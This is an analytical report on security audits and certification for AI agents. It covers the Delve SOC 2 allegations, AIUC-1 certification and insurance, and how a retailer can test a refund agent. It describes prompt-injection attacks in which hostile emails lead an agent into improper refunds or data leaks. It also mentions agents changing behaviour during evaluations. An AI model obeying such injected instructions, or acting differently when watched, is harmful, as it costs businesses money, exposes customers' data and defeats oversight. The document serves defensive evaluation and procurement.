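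Y Combinator's removal of Delve is weak evidence about the SOC 2 reports, because it may have been a response to something other than the audits. DeepDelver had also accused Delve of selling software from another Y Combinator company, Sim, as its own. Part II of DeepDelver's *Delve* includes an email in which Sim's team wrote that it had no agreement allowing Delve to sell the software without attribution. Kaushik answered that the software's open-source license permits commercial use and that Delve had rebuilt much of it.

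At least one lawsuit, in a federal court in Texas, includes the accusations about the reports. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary, the complaint cites at least 494 fabricated reports. That number matches DeepDelver's count of SOC 2 files, so the complaint probably repeats the same evidence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the accusations, and no regulator or prosecutor appears to have announced a case against Delve.

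### Two breached customers

The Texas lawsuit is mainly about a breach involving LiteLLM, a free software library that many programs use to connect to language models. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In late March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The plaintiffs sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. They argue that the false certificates made LiteLLM look safe to companies such as Mercor, which was not a Delve customer itself.

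Context AI, another Delve customer, also suffered a breach, but two cases can't show that bad audits led to the breaches. At the 1.2% annual rate in Liu's data on listed companies, about 20 of Delve's 1,700 customers would have a breach each year even if all their audits were sound. Startups may have a different rate, so this is a rough estimate. People were also looking for breaches at Delve's customers by then, and paid less attention to which audit software other breached companies had used. To find out whether Delve's customers were breached more often, a researcher would have to compare their breach rate with that of similar companies that used other vendors.

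A sound audit would have prevented the LiteLLM breach only if it had covered how the company publishes its free library, the auditor had found the weakness that exposed the publishing credentials, and the company had fixed it before the attack. A SOC 2 report on a company's paid service might leave out the free library, and an auditor who checks a sample of controls can easily miss the one account that an attacker later uses. Even if each of the three steps had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 22%.

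LiteLLM's maker left Delve after the breach and announced it would get new certificates through a competitor, Vanta. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old ones were inadequate. But a company whose certificates had become an embarrassment would probably have switched even if they were adequate.

Mercor's own security may have mattered too. HR Dive counted at least four other class actions over the breach in a California federal court. In one, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor didn't use multi-factor authentication or encrypt its data. If that is true, Mercor could have limited the damage itself, whether or not LiteLLM's certificates were reliable.

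### What the AICPA did

The AICPA responded to the broader problem of fast reports in two articles, neither of which mentions Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, from April 2026, explains how the profession's existing ethics code applies to auditors who work with software vendors. It warns about several common arrangements:

- The auditor depends on one vendor for most referrals.
- The vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
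- The vendor sets a fixed deadline, regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to the evidence.

An auditor who can't adequately reduce a serious threat to independence should turn down the work or end the arrangement. The code may also prohibit advertising a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver recalls being told that Delve had never failed an audit. A buyer should take that as a warning, because if every customer passes, a pass can't distinguish one customer from another.

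The second measure concerns peer review, in which accountants inspect samples of another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the AICPA sent to reviewers in May. One SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a reviewer needs a second to recognize copied work. So a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The reviewer compares them with each other and with the previous year's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably classify the work as "nonconforming", meaning it seriously fails professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or get an outsider to review its finished reports.

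From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases, an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions.

### What comparing reports can catch

Comparing five reports should expose a firm that copies all of them, but is less reliable if the firm copies only some. If a firm uses the same untested results in 30% of its reports and a reviewer picks five at random, the chance of picking at least two copies is about 47%. If the firm copies 10%, the chance falls to about 8%. A reviewer can improve the odds by choosing reports that the firm finished unusually quickly.

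A firm could also avoid detection by varying the text. The leaked reports were easy to match because they shared whole sentences, including the same missing word. A language model could easily write 259 different accounts of tests that nobody performed. Reviewers would then have to check whether the evidence in the auditor's files supports the results, which takes much longer than comparing the wording.

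Even that might not be enough if a vendor or customer invented the evidence. A peer reviewer mostly reads the records the auditor kept, whereas the engineers in Gujarat repeated the measurements. A closer equivalent would be to visit some of the auditor's clients, get a list from payroll of employees who recently left, and check whether their accounts still work.

Reports can also be similar for legitimate reasons. Five small companies that run the same kind of service on the same cloud may reasonably have nearly the same controls. The alert therefore directs reviewers to the parts that require judgment about a particular client, such as the assessment of its risks.

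The comparison also can't reveal that an honest audit covered the wrong risks. Suppose an auditor visits five sellers of refund agents, chooses different samples at each, finds real exceptions and writes five distinct reports. All five cover employee accounts, backups and laptops, but none covers hostile emails. A peer reviewer would have no reason to object, because the auditor tested each seller's controls properly.

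### Fabrication, shallow testing and the wrong question

A SOC 2 report can mislead a buyer in three ways that need different remedies. Suppose a seller's report states that former employees lose their access within three days:

| Failure | What happened | Would comparing reports expose it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody checked any accounts | Often, if the firm copied the text | A second person checking the same accounts |
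| Shallow testing | The auditor took a manager's word for it, or looked at a single screenshot | Sometimes, if every client got the same superficial test | Larger samples, with evidence from the whole period |
| The wrong question | The auditor checked every leaver and the statement is true, but the retailer concludes that the agent resists hostile emails | No | Attacking the agent |

The most serious accusations against Delve and its auditors are of fabrication, but DeepDelver also describes shallow testing. Employees took screenshots of their laptop settings only once, and the screenshots showed neither the user's name nor the device. An auditor could honestly inspect every screenshot and still not know whether the laptops stayed secure for the three months the report covered.

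The right remedy depends on what was wrong with the original audit. Delve's free new audits could correct fabricated results if the new auditors do their work. They would help less with shallow testing if the auditors accepted the same screenshots. Even a thorough new audit of the same controls wouldn't help a buyer who was using the report to answer the wrong question.

One report can also have more than one of these problems. Lovable, whose AI builds software, used Delve but got its SOC 2 report from a different audit firm, Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver found that Prescient had written tests and conclusions specifically for Lovable. But the description of Lovable's system contained Delve's standard text, including remote-access protections that weren't on the list of controls Prescient tested. A buyer who read about those protections in an audited report would naturally assume the auditor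 had checked them.

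## Certification backed by insurance: AIUC-1

Only an attack can show the retailer how an agent responds to hostile emails. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes such attacks. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the certification in 2025 and pairs it with insurance against some of the losses an agent can cause. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because certifying agents carelessly would lead to more claims.

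### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators, reproduces the standard's release of July 15, 2026. It has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test the agent with prompt injection and other attacks |
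| Safety | 12 | Block harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict what the agent can do with its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's actions |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

AIUC can revise the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which release a certificate refers to. The requirements contain 130 more specific controls. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, half are mandatory and half are optional, depending on what the agent does.

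AIUC's submission uses an unauthorized refund as an example. Requirement D003 says that the seller must restrict unsafe tool calls. A tool call is the agent's use of other software, such as a payment system. As evidence, the seller provides the settings that control which tools the agent can use, the limits on transactions, and records of past tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Under requirement D004, outsiders must test the tool calls at least every three months. The evidence is a report on attempts to make the agent take unauthorized actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its role.

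Under a third requirement, E004, the seller has to define which product changes need formal approval, name a person responsible for each kind, and record the approvals. The standard's examples include a new model and any change that raises or lowers the agent's test performance by 10%.

These requirements are much closer to the retailer's worries than a typical SOC 2 report is. But D003 doesn't specify an amount for the transaction limit. A seller could meet it by capping refunds at $50 or at $5,000, so the retailer still has to ask what the cap is.

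### Document review and attacks

Six of AIUC-1's 51 requirements call for outsiders to test the agent's behavior. The tests cover tool calls, hostile inputs, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's role, invented facts and customer-defined risks. Most of the other 45 requirements rely on policies, settings and records. For example, the main evidence on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, is the model developer's own test results.

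Outside auditors check the controls, and AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, one of the audit firms, says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials, but Limebear writes that the auditor decides. AIUC's account is probably right, since it runs the scheme. The difference matters because an auditor with the final say could refuse a certificate that AIUC wanted to grant.

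Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's process begins with a search for gaps, which the seller fixes before the test attacks and the audit. The certificate lasts 12 months, with a full audit every year and new test attacks every quarter.

Quarterly attacks suit agents better than a yearly audit because sellers replace models so often. But if the refund agent's seller changes the model the day after a retest, three months may pass before AIUC attacks the new version. Until then, the retailer depends on the seller's own tests, which the standard also requires before major changes.

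### The ElevenLabs certificate

ElevenLabs sells a platform that companies use to build voice agents for customer support, sales and other work. On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had obtained the AIUC-1 certificate and was the first company with an insurance policy based on it.

ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, covering security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. The test scenarios imitated documented failures of AI systems, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment".

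The announcement doesn't give the number of tests the agents failed. A 2% failure rate would mean about 117 failures, and the company could still have published the same sentence. The July release of the standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate either. If the tests were split evenly, each category would have about 417, and zero failures in 417 independent tests would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.7%. But if only 50 of the tests used prompt injection, zero failures would put the bound for prompt injection at about 6%. ElevenLabs also doesn't say whether the attacks adapted to its defenses.

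Better figures exist. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, writes that the certification process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category and that the certified company receives a full report. Sellers may be discouraged from publishing these figures because AIUC requires them to limit public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics that could help attackers. That requirement doesn't prevent a seller from showing a customer the report under a confidentiality agreement.

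The certificate covers ElevenLabs' own agent platform. ElevenLabs says agents that customers build on it are "up to 75% of the way" to certification, so each customer's agent needs its own certificate. That is sensible, because a customer who connects the agent to a payment system adds risks that the platform's tests didn't cover.

Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent built on the platform in four weeks. Its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. The testing could still have been thorough, because the platform already had many of the safeguards and running thousands of automated attacks takes little of the customer's time. In a SOC 2 examination, so little effort would be a bad sign.

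### What the policy covers

According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* adds that it can cover agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. Neither the two articles nor ElevenLabs name the insurers or give the exclusions, limits or price. It is also unclear whether a customer's agent needs its own certificate to be covered.

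Whether the insurance was useful to the retailer would depend on these details. Suppose a fraudster's hidden instructions lead the agent to issue $30,000 in refunds. A policy that covers only false information and data leaks might pay nothing. ElevenLabs says its agents' "actions" can be insured, which might include refunds. Even if it did, a $10,000 limit would leave the retailer with $20,000 of the loss.

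### Later certificates and more auditors

In November 2026, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in a category doesn't show how well BlackLine's agents did in the tests.

Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, also holds the certificate. Of these products, it is the most similar to the refund agent. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page for buyers, presents the certificate as a structured way to assess whether a seller has tested and managed an agent's risks. The retailer would still need to know how often Fin failed the tests of its tool calls.

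The number of auditors has grown too. AIUC accredited Schellman first, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November. In October the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a review that The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1. Bramwell reported that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI agents. A combined review would let the retailer check both the seller's company and its agent, though each part would keep its own limitations.

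### How insurance could make certificates more accurate

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Kvist compares AIUC's approach to car insurance, where drivers can pay less if their cars have airbags. The argument goes like this:

1. AIUC certifies an agent, and an insurer covers some of the losses it causes.
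2. If the agent is weaker than the certificate suggests, there are more losses and more claims.
3. If AIUC bears part of the cost of those claims, it loses money on inaccurate certificates.
4. AIUC therefore tests carefully, and the insurance costs more for weaker agents.
5. Sellers repair their agents to get a certificate and a lower premium.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers of advanced AI to carry liability insurance. An auditor hired by the developer risks little by being lenient, whereas an insurer can lose its own money if it underestimates the risk. AIUC's arrangement only partly matches this proposal, because sellers still choose their auditors and don't have to buy the insurance.

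The third step depends on how much the certifier stands to lose. Certifying a weak agent costs it more than it earns only if

share of losses it bears × fraction of losses that lead to paid claims × extra losses > earnings from the certificate

Suppose a certifier earns $40,000 from certifying a refund agent, including any commission on the insurance, and the agent's weaknesses cause $200,000 in extra losses, meaning losses that the premium doesn't cover. If all of these losses lead to paid claims and the certifier bears the full amount, it loses $160,000 overall. If it bears only 10%, it pays $20,000 and still makes $20,000. It loses money on the bad certificate only if it bears more than 20%. If only half of the losses lead to paid claims, that threshold rises to 40%.

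#### Who bears the losses

AIUC's founders say the company would lose money directly from losses on certified agents. But TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policies. These statements could both be true if, for example, AIUC's commission shrinks when claims rise. AIUC's share of the losses doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is closer to 1% or 50%.

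*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million and repeats the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. AIUC couldn't cover such a loss with $40 million, so other insurers would have to bear most of it.

Those insurers could also give AIUC a reason to certify carefully, even if AIUC bore none of the losses. If certified agents led to too many claims, the insurers could stop relying on its certificates. That might take years, because they would first need enough claims to notice the problem. Insurers can also protect themselves by excluding certain risks, setting low limits or charging everyone more. In ElevenLabs' announcement, Kvist presents the insurers' willingness to offer coverage as a sign that they trust the certificates. Without knowing the limits, exclusions and price, the retailer can't tell how much they trust them.

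#### Whether anyone notices the losses

Because leaks often go unnoticed, insurance gives AIUC more reason to test refunds carefully than to test for leaks, even if both are covered.

The retailer also has to show that the agent caused the loss, rather than an employee or an ordinary scam. AIUC's standard helps by requiring records of tool calls. Logs of the agent's complete chain of actions would also help settle a disputed claim, as would protection that reveals whether someone has altered the logs, but the standard makes both optional.

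Claims may also arrive in bursts. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents, so one flaw could affect many of them at once. AIUC recommends that regulators monitor how many institutions depend on the same model or platform. Several years without claims could mean that the certificates are accurate or that nobody has found such a flaw yet.

#### Whether premiums follow the test results

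When AIUC launched, Goldman reported that prices would reflect how safe each system was. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile, describes the insurance as "priced on the audit". No published prices show whether this happens.

Suppose two certified refund agents each receive 10,000 hostile emails a year, each asking for a $200 refund. One agent pays 0.4% of them and loses $8,000, while the other pays 4% and loses $80,000. An insurer that charges each seller $50,000 collects $100,000 and pays out $88,000, so it makes a profit without knowing which agent is safer.

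At that flat price, insurance could make matters worse. The seller of the weaker agent is covered for $80,000 in losses, so it has less reason to fix the agent. The seller of the safer agent pays $50,000 to insure against $8,000 in losses, and may drop the policy unless it helps to win customers. If it does, the insurer has to raise its price above $80,000, much as in Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

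Now suppose the premiums are $10,000 and $90,000. The weaker seller can save $80,000 a year by making its agent as safe as the other one, which would pay for a lot of repairs. The retailer could also compare the sellers' premiums for the same coverage to help judge which agent is safer, which it can't tell from the certificate because both sellers have the same one.

To set such prices, an insurer must estimate expected losses, which equal the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. AIUC's tests can estimate only the share that succeed, and only for attacks like those in the test. Insurers would still have to learn from experience how often fraudsters attack and how much they take, although ElevenLabs says the tests generate the "empirical risk profiles" that insurers require.

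### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certifications for years, cites Zack Korman's argument that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

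A strict standard or a difficult test may drive away applicants. If AIUC refuses a certificate, it can also lose an insurance sale. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas other organizations oversee the auditors for SOC 2 and the ISO standards. arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-pays credit ratings. TBPN Digest's account of an interview with Kvist also mentions Moody's, a rating agency, but as a model for the standard. AIUC answers the criticism by pointing to its insurance business. Rating agencies didn't have to pay investors when highly rated bonds failed, so AIUC would have a better incentive than they did if it bears enough of the losses. AIUC has not disclosed its share of the losses, so this argument is promising but unproven.

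Combining the roles could also make the tests better, because a certifier that sees the insurance claims can learn which attacks cost customers money and add them to the next quarter's tests. A separate testing company might never see the claims. Kvist cites car insurers' crash tests as a precedent, and told Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". But a tester funded by insurers doesn't need fees from the carmakers it criticizes, whereas AIUC's applicants sign the certification contract themselves and presumably pay for it.

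Two of Zeltser's other criticisms would apply even if AIUC sold no insurance. The seller decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the assessment covers, so a vague scope may leave out the version a customer uses. The seller also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't sell advice, which removes the conflict between advising sellers and assessing them, but it still has an incentive to please the sellers who hire it.

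Zeltser also warns that sellers can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. In the July release, documents are enough for both society requirements, but sellers need outside tests for three of the twelve safety requirements.

AIUC acknowledges some of these problems. In its submission, it discloses its commercial interest in outside assessments and states that a certificate can't replace a buyer's own judgment. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests all miss the same kind of attack, every agent it certifies could be vulnerable to it.

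### Data that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of insurance claims involving certified and uncertified agents that do similar work, have similar refund limits and carry the same coverage. If 20% of uncertified refund agents and 10% of certified ones led to a claim in a year, a researcher would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Incident counts would be better than claims alone because, as with Cyber Essentials, customers may not claim for all their losses.

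AIUC probably can't make this comparison on its own. Kvist says insurers offer the coverage to companies that earn the certificate, so AIUC's partners may cover few or no uncertified agents. Other insurers or a group of retailers would have to supply the figures on uncertified agents. The researchers would also have to account for the possibility that careful sellers are more likely to apply for certification.

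AIUC and its partners could instead compare certified refund agents with each other, by counting incidents per 10,000 emails among agents that failed more of the tests and among those that failed fewer. If the rates were about the same, the tests would be a poor guide to the losses the retailer cares about. If the agents that failed more tests had three times the rate of incidents, the retailer would have a good reason to ask every seller for its test results.

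AIUC could publish other useful figures now. The number of applicants it has refused would show whether the certificate excludes anyone. Results from before and after the repairs would show whether certification makes agents harder to attack. AIUC could also disclose what share of each claim it pays, since its reply to Zeltser and Korman depends on that figure.

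## How buyers use the evidence, and how they could test it

An audit report or a test result protects a buyer only if somebody reads it and acts on it. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish companies about how their companies prove to business customers that their software is secure. Six of the interviewees later discussed the findings at a workshop.

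Several of the suppliers' stories suggest that customers care more about who signed a report than about what is in it. One supplier said customers ask questions during the sales pitch but are satisfied once they see the name of a large audit firm: "If PwC says it's OK, it's OK." Another had a customer who liked the product but whose data protection officer wouldn't allow the purchase without a SOC 2 report or something similar. Large customers also send questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions. When one supplier asked what some of the questions meant, customers admitted more than once that they didn't know.

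Small customers asked for much less, and some assumed that a supplier using Microsoft's products must be secure enough. One small client asked for a certificate because its own customers wanted one, but the supplier refused to get it unless the client paid. A retailer with 20 employees can expect similar answers from suppliers.

Some customers looked more closely, running their own penetration tests or attending meetings where the supplier showed them its systems and code and answered questions. Asadi and colleagues heard only from suppliers, and only from a small group of volunteers, so the study can't show how many buyers read what they receive.

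Two accounting researchers have studied investors instead of customers. *The impact of the type of cybersecurity assurance service and cybersecurity incidents* (Perols, 2024) compares types of assurance (an accountant's independent report on a company's security). *Three Studies on Cybersecurity Disclosure and Assurance* (Navarro Velez, 2019) reports experiments on how investors react to a breach. Investors found managers more credible and valued the company more highly if it had voluntarily obtained assurance on how it managed security risks. The effect was strongest in industries where investors didn't expect such assurance. These experiments measure how much assurance persuades investors, but can't show whether the investors were right to be persuaded.

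Buyers who do read the evidence may still learn little about the product's security. According to the *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, buyers often check how a software maker protects its own company but neglect how it protects the product. Many compliance standards cover the company, but relatively few cover the product.

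### Seven checks

The retailer could choose a refund agent as follows. The first checks are cheap and may show that the later ones aren't worth the money.

The retailer should first compare the scope of each piece of evidence with the product named in the contract. If the seller's SOC 2 report covers its older help desk software and the refund agent came out after the audit period, the report contains no evidence about the agent. An hour spent checking scope can save the retailer from evaluating a report, however good, that covers a different product.

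Next, the retailer should ask which tests the agent failed and what the seller changed afterwards. Attackers who try hard usually find an attack that works, so a seller with no failures to report may not have looked for any. A useful answer describes the attack, how often it worked and whether it still works after the change.

The same goes for SOC 2 reports. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) says a thoughtful report with findings can tell buyers more than a clean one. It recommends checking whether the auditor did more than ask employees if each control works, and warns about the "test of one", in which the auditor examines only one instance of a control. An auditor who inspects a single security alert learns that the system produces alerts, but not whether anyone dealt with them during the rest of the year. KPMG sells audits, so it benefits when buyers demand thorough ones, but the retailer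 can check both points in the report itself.

The third check is to ask who chose and paid the tester, since a seller can pick a lenient one. IANS Research suggests asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with the seller's compliance software vendor and how many clients it audits a year. The seller will have paid for most of the evidence, so the retailer can't reject it all for that reason, but it can use the answers to decide how much to verify.

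For the fourth check, the retailer picks five to ten controls at random and asks for the records behind them. IANS Research recommends this to companies checking their own trust centers, but a customer can do the same to a seller. If the seller states on the page that former employees lose access within three days, the retailer can ask for the departure dates of the last five employees who left and the log entries that show when their accounts were closed. The seller can remove the names. The retailer should choose the controls itself and set a short deadline, so that the seller has little time to create missing records.

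Suppose a trust center lists 50 controls and the seller has no records for 15 of them. If the retailer picks eight controls at random, the chance of picking at least one of those 15 is about 96%. If only five lack records, the chance is 60%, and if only one does, it is 16%. Random selection will therefore probably expose a page that is largely made up, as DeepDelver alleged Delve's pages were, but it will probably miss a single gap. The retailer should always check the controls it most depends on, such as the refund limit, as well as the random ones.

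The fifth check is an adaptive test of the agent with the retailer's own settings. The seller may have tested the agent without a payment system, or with a lower refund limit. The retailer can open a trial account, fill it with invented customers and connect the payment system in test mode. A hired specialist then tries to get refunds and other customers' details. Before the test, the retailer should write down what counts as a failure, including store credit and free replacements. It should also send a few hundred ordinary emails, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass the security test.

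The attacks should look like normal email and arrive without warning, because both the seller and the agent may react to a test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other government agencies co-wrote, warns that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation.

The retailer should repeat the test when the seller changes the model, because the old results describe a product it no longer uses. Repeating the test is cheaper than the first test if the specialist saved the attacks, because an employee can send them again in an afternoon. The saved attacks will show whether an old weakness has returned, but finding new weaknesses requires new attacks. OpenAI also recommends a fresh security review when an agent gets new tools, more access to data or more autonomy.

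Finally, the retailer should put the important promises into the contract, because otherwise it may have no right to test the agent or hear about changes. The US government's terms for buying AI are a useful model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA) introduced them in October. The government may test the language model and stop using it at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less accurate.

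Seven days may be too long for the retailer to wait. If the seller reports a change a week after making it, a weakened agent with a daily refund limit of $500 could already have lost $3,500. The retailer should ask for notice before the change. It also needs a clause on who pays for improper refunds, which the GSA's terms don't settle. The liability cap that Will describes applies only to the cost of shutting a system down after the government ends a contract for cause, and it limits the contractor's share to 25% of the affected order.

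### What a small buyer can afford

The next table gives rough estimates of the work for a retailer with 20 employees.

| Check | Work involved | Realistic for a small retailer? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scope with the product | About an hour | Yes |
| Ask for failures and fixes | An email, perhaps a confidentiality agreement | Yes, but the seller may refuse |
| Ask who chose and paid the tester | The same email | Yes |
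| Check random controls | Half a day | Yes, if the seller cooperates |
| Run an adaptive test | A specialist for at least two days | Sometimes, or together with other buyers |
| Retest after model changes | An afternoon with saved attacks | Yes, after a first test |
| Negotiate the contract | A lawyer and some bargaining power | Often not |

A retailer that can't negotiate can still choose a monthly contract over a three-year one. Being able to leave after a month gives it some of the protection that a larger customer would get from special terms.

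Small buyers can also benefit from the demands of large ones. A supplier told Asadi and colleagues that once it had satisfied its strictest clients, everybody else was happy. The retailer could ask what the seller's largest customer tested and what the seller changed as a result. This helps only if the large customer uses the same agent in a similar way, because a bank that uses it to answer questions about opening hours, for example, has no reason to test refunds.

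Buyers could also share the cost of a test. If a thorough test costs $20,000, ten retailers that use the same agent would each pay $2,000. The retailers would choose the tester, so the seller couldn't pick a lenient one. The seller is also less likely to refuse a test requested by ten customers than by one. Because the retailers will set up the agent differently, the shared test should cover what their setups have in common, and each retailer should check its own refund limit and account access.

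An eleventh retailer may wait for the others to pay and then ask to see the report. If enough retailers do this, nobody commissions the test. A trade association could instead pay for the test from membership fees. A company that hosts online shops could also pay, but it would have a conflict of interest if it sold the agent too.

### Choosing between two sellers

Suppose two companies offer the retailer a refund agent at the same price. Seller A has a security badge and scores 91 out of 100 on a scorecard based on documents. Seller B has neither, but it shares a seven-page report from a testing firm it hired in September. The firm sent B's agent 400 hostile emails. The agent paid 24 improper refunds and disclosed another customer's details five times.

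The report also describes B's repairs. B changed the payment system so that refunds can go only to the card used to pay for the order, and it restricted the agent to the account of the customer who wrote in. The firm then sent 400 new emails. The agent disclosed nothing, but it paid three improper refunds, all for goods that the customers had never returned. The report covers only email, and B replaced the model in November.

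A's badge is weak evidence because most insecure sellers could get it, and A's score of 91 adds little if it rests on the same documents. B's report is narrow, but it covers the right product and the right attacks. Three failures in 400 mean that the September version would probably fail on less than 2% of emails like those in the test. Even so, a manager who compares A's score with B's list of failures might well choose A.

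The retailer can also verify B's repairs. It can place an order with one card, ask for a refund to another and see whether the payment system rejects the request. If it does, that attack fails regardless of B's choice of model.

Vendor A's lack of a test report doesn't show that its agent is worse, so the retailer asks for one and offers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Vendor A replies that nobody has tested the refund agent by attacking it, so the vendor doesn't know how often attacks succeed either.

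The retailer then hires a specialist for two days to attack both agents in trial accounts that use the retailer's settings. Out of 200 attacks on each agent, A's pays 30 improper refunds (15%) and B's pays 8 (4%). B's rate is higher than in the September retest, perhaps because of the new model or a better attacker. But the same attacker tested both agents in the same week, and the gap between them is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

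If the retailer expects 2,000 hostile emails a year, it can estimate what each agent would cost under different permissions. Assume that fraudsters ask for $200, or $50 if that is the limit. In the last setup, an employee also approves every refund, which costs $6,000 a year in wages and stops nine out of ten improper refunds.

| Permissions | Yearly cost with A | Yearly cost with B |
|---|---|---|
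| No limit | $60,000 | $16,000 |
| $50 per refund | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| $50 per refund, with an employee's approval | $7,500 | $6,400 |

The limit saves more money than choosing the better agent. With the limit, employee approval is worth paying for with A but not with B. So the best setup with A costs $3,500 a year more than the best setup with B. If A's price fell by $5,000 a year, A would be cheaper as far as refunds are concerned.

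The totals are rough because real fraudsters may be less skilled or more persistent than the specialist. But after a few months, the retailer can update the totals from its own accounts.

Leaks need a different approach, partly because the retailer can't undo them. Even if neither agent disclosed anything in the 200 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 30 leaks a year. To be confident of fewer than one leak a year, the retailer would have to see about 6,000 attacks fail in a row, which is far more than it can afford to test.

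So the retailer should rely on permissions for this risk. B's agent can open only the sender's account, and an employee can check that in a few minutes. Fraudsters can forge a sender's address, so B's agent should also reply only to the address on file. A's agent can open any account, and A offers no setting to change that. The retailer should therefore choose B, even if A offers the discount.

If A's were the only agent on the market, the retailer could still use it without giving it access to customer accounts. The agent could answer questions about delivery times and return policies, and employees would handle refunds. A test is most useful for losses that are small, frequent and reversible, because the retailer can measure them and correct its estimate. When one failure would be serious and permanent, the retailer should take away the permission that makes it possible.

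### What governments advise buyers to do

Official guidance covers most of the seven checks, but no single document covers them all. CISA's guide suggests asking about product security before the purchase, writing requirements into the contract, and continuing to assess the seller afterwards. Some of the evidence is free for a small buyer. For example, anyone can look up whether the seller has a public policy that allows outsiders to test its products. CISA also wants online services to keep security logs for at least six months and give customers access to them at no extra charge. The guide has no questions about prompt injection, and the seller's answers are of little use to a buyer who only collects them.

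FedRAMP, the US program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has independent assessors check such answers. In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that a new certification route, 20x, was open to providers generally. Assessors have to find out whether each security measure exists and works. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider first confirms that a firewall's rules for blocking traffic are in place, and then that the firewall is blocking traffic. For the refund agent, this would mean looking up the $50 limit in the settings and then requesting a $51 refund.

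Under these rules, assessors must do more than review documents or screenshots. They must report failures and disagreements, and the provider can't change the meaning of their findings. Most providers need this assessment every year, but it is optional for the lowest class. Schellman notes that a provider can use an existing SOC 2 report to enter that class. A buyer should therefore check the class of a certificate as well as its name.

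FedRAMP also tested a way to reduce the assessor's influence. In the 20x pilot, according to FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors reported their findings but could not recommend whether a service should pass, because FedRAMP made that decision itself. Providers still hired the assessor in most cases, but they couldn't get a favorable verdict by choosing a lenient one. Providers also had to run automated checks of their systems every three or seven days, depending on their certification level.

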